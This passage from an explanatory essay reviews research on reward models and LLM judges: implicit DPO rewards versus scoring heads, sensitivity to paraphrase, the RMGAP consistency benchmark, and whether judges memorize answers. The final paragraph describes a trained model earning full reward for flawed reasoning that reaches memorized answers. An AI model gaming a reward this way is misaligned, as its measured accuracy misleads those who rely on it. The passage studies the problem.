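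Researchers trained reward models from Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of one valid and one invalid route through a network. Some used a scoring head. Others, called implicit reward models, used the DPO score, which depends on how much more likely the response has become during training. Both kinds ranked every training pair correctly. On the test pairs, the scoring-head models got 98.0% right and the implicit models 99.3%. But the implicit models never wrote a valid route when asked to, even for networks in the training data.

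Razin and colleagues also proved that this can happen in general. Let δ be the margin by which the reward of every correct response must exceed that of every incorrect one, and β the constant in the DPO score. An implicit reward model can achieve that margin even if

probability of a correct response after training ≤ probability before training × *e*^(δ/β)

With δ = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is *e*², or about 7.4. A model that wrote a correct response once in a billion attempts could become a perfect verifier and still write a correct response only about seven times in a billion.

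A judge that can't solve its training questions may still have stored something that helps it recognize their answers. Getting better at solving them would be stronger evidence that it remembers the answers, especially if it answered immediately and improved much less on unseen questions. The experiment also shows that a small judge can learn a checking rule that works almost perfectly on test pairs when the rule is simple enough. It measured the trained judges' accuracy on the training pairs themselves, not on new responses to the training questions, so it doesn't give a question gap.

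Researchers can also check whether a model that solves problems has memorized a solution by comparing its working with the published one. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from Minerva, a model trained further on mathematical and scientific text. One problem asks for the speed of a particle whose position at time *t* is (3 sin *t*/4, 3 cos *t*/4). The published solution divides the circumference of its circular path by the time for one revolution. Minerva differentiated the position and got the same answer, 3/4. It evidently hadn't copied the published solution, though a model could still remember a final answer and write different working. The same comparison could help with a judge that writes explanations. If its explanations for seen questions closely match the teacher's even when the new responses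 contain different mistakes, it is probably repeating them from memory.

### What happens when the wording changes

Razin and colleagues' main experiment concerns the wording of responses. They trained reward models of both kinds from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They then tested the reward models on ordinary held-out responses, on paraphrased or translated versions of those responses, and on mathematics and code.

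The implicit reward models tended to do worse than those with scoring heads on the ordinary and reworded responses, but about as well or better on mathematics and code. The researchers' analysis of how training changes the scores helps explain this. When training raises an implicit model's score for one response, the score for a paraphrase may stay the same or even fall. A scoring head computes its score from the backbone's internal representation, which can be similar for both versions. The main conclusions also held for reward models whose score is the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good.

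The test changed the responses shown to these trained judges but not the questions, and the researchers didn't compare seen questions with unseen ones. It still shows that a judge can depend on particular words without having memorized any answers. This matters for a question gap because a generator's new responses to an old question often reuse phrases from its earlier ones. Paraphrasing the responses to both seen and unseen questions would show how much of the gap depends on particular wording. The finding doesn't carry over directly to Singh and colleagues' DPO judges, which learned to write verdicts instead of scoring responses by their probability.

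In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) changed the wording of the prompts instead. Their benchmark has 1,097 cases, each with four responses in different styles. For each response they wrote a prompt that made it the best choice, such as a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery or for an explanation suitable for teenagers. They had language models paraphrase each prompt twice. A reward model counts as consistent on a prompt only if it ranks the four responses in the same order for all three wordings. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, so a model that ranked them at random each time would pass about once in 576 attempts.

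Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best one preferred the intended response in about 70% of pairs and ranked it first among four responses in 49% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. Models with scoring heads tended to combine accuracy and consistency better than models that write out their judgments. They also did better than implicit reward models, as in Razin and colleagues' tests. For example, a Tulu 3 reward model with a scoring head was right on 62.7% of pairs, and the corresponding DPO model on 55.4%.

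The benchmark tests whether a reward model follows a request for a certain style, so its scores aren't direct evidence of whether the model remembers correct answers. Inconsistency isn't evidence of memorizing either, because a model can be sensitive to wording on questions it has never seen. A test for memory would use the same measure to compare a trained judge's consistency on seen and unseen questions. If the judge is relying on the exact wording of the seen questions, paraphrasing should reduce its consistency more on those.

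### When remembering is legitimate

One could reply that some of what a judge learns from a single question is real knowledge, which a judge ought to have. A teacher who has marked the same exam for years knows which answers are right and where students go wrong, and we don't consider that cheating. Singh and colleagues themselves conclude that exposing judges to the questions they are likely to evaluate can greatly improve their accuracy.

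That advice is good when the questions are fixed, as they were for the TruthfulQA judge. It also makes sense for stable facts. A judge that has learned a compound's boiling point from one question can use it to grade answers to another, and knowing the fact may be the only way to check the claim.

A judge that remembers answers can misgrade responses when the answer key is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 MT-Bench reference answers they examined, all written by GPT-4, were incorrect or inconsistent. One gave a triangle's area as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error. A judge that had learned this answer would reject correct solutions, and a test that used the same key would count those rejections as right. A correct answer can also become wrong later, for instance when a question asks for a current tax rate or when someone reuses a problem with different numbers.

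Remembering the answer also can't help a judge choose between two responses that both reach it when only one has sound reasoning. A judge that relies on memory will accept a solution with two errors that cancel out. If that judge supplies the reward for training another model, the model will get full credit for such solutions, and its reasoning can get worse while its measured accuracy on those questions stays the same.
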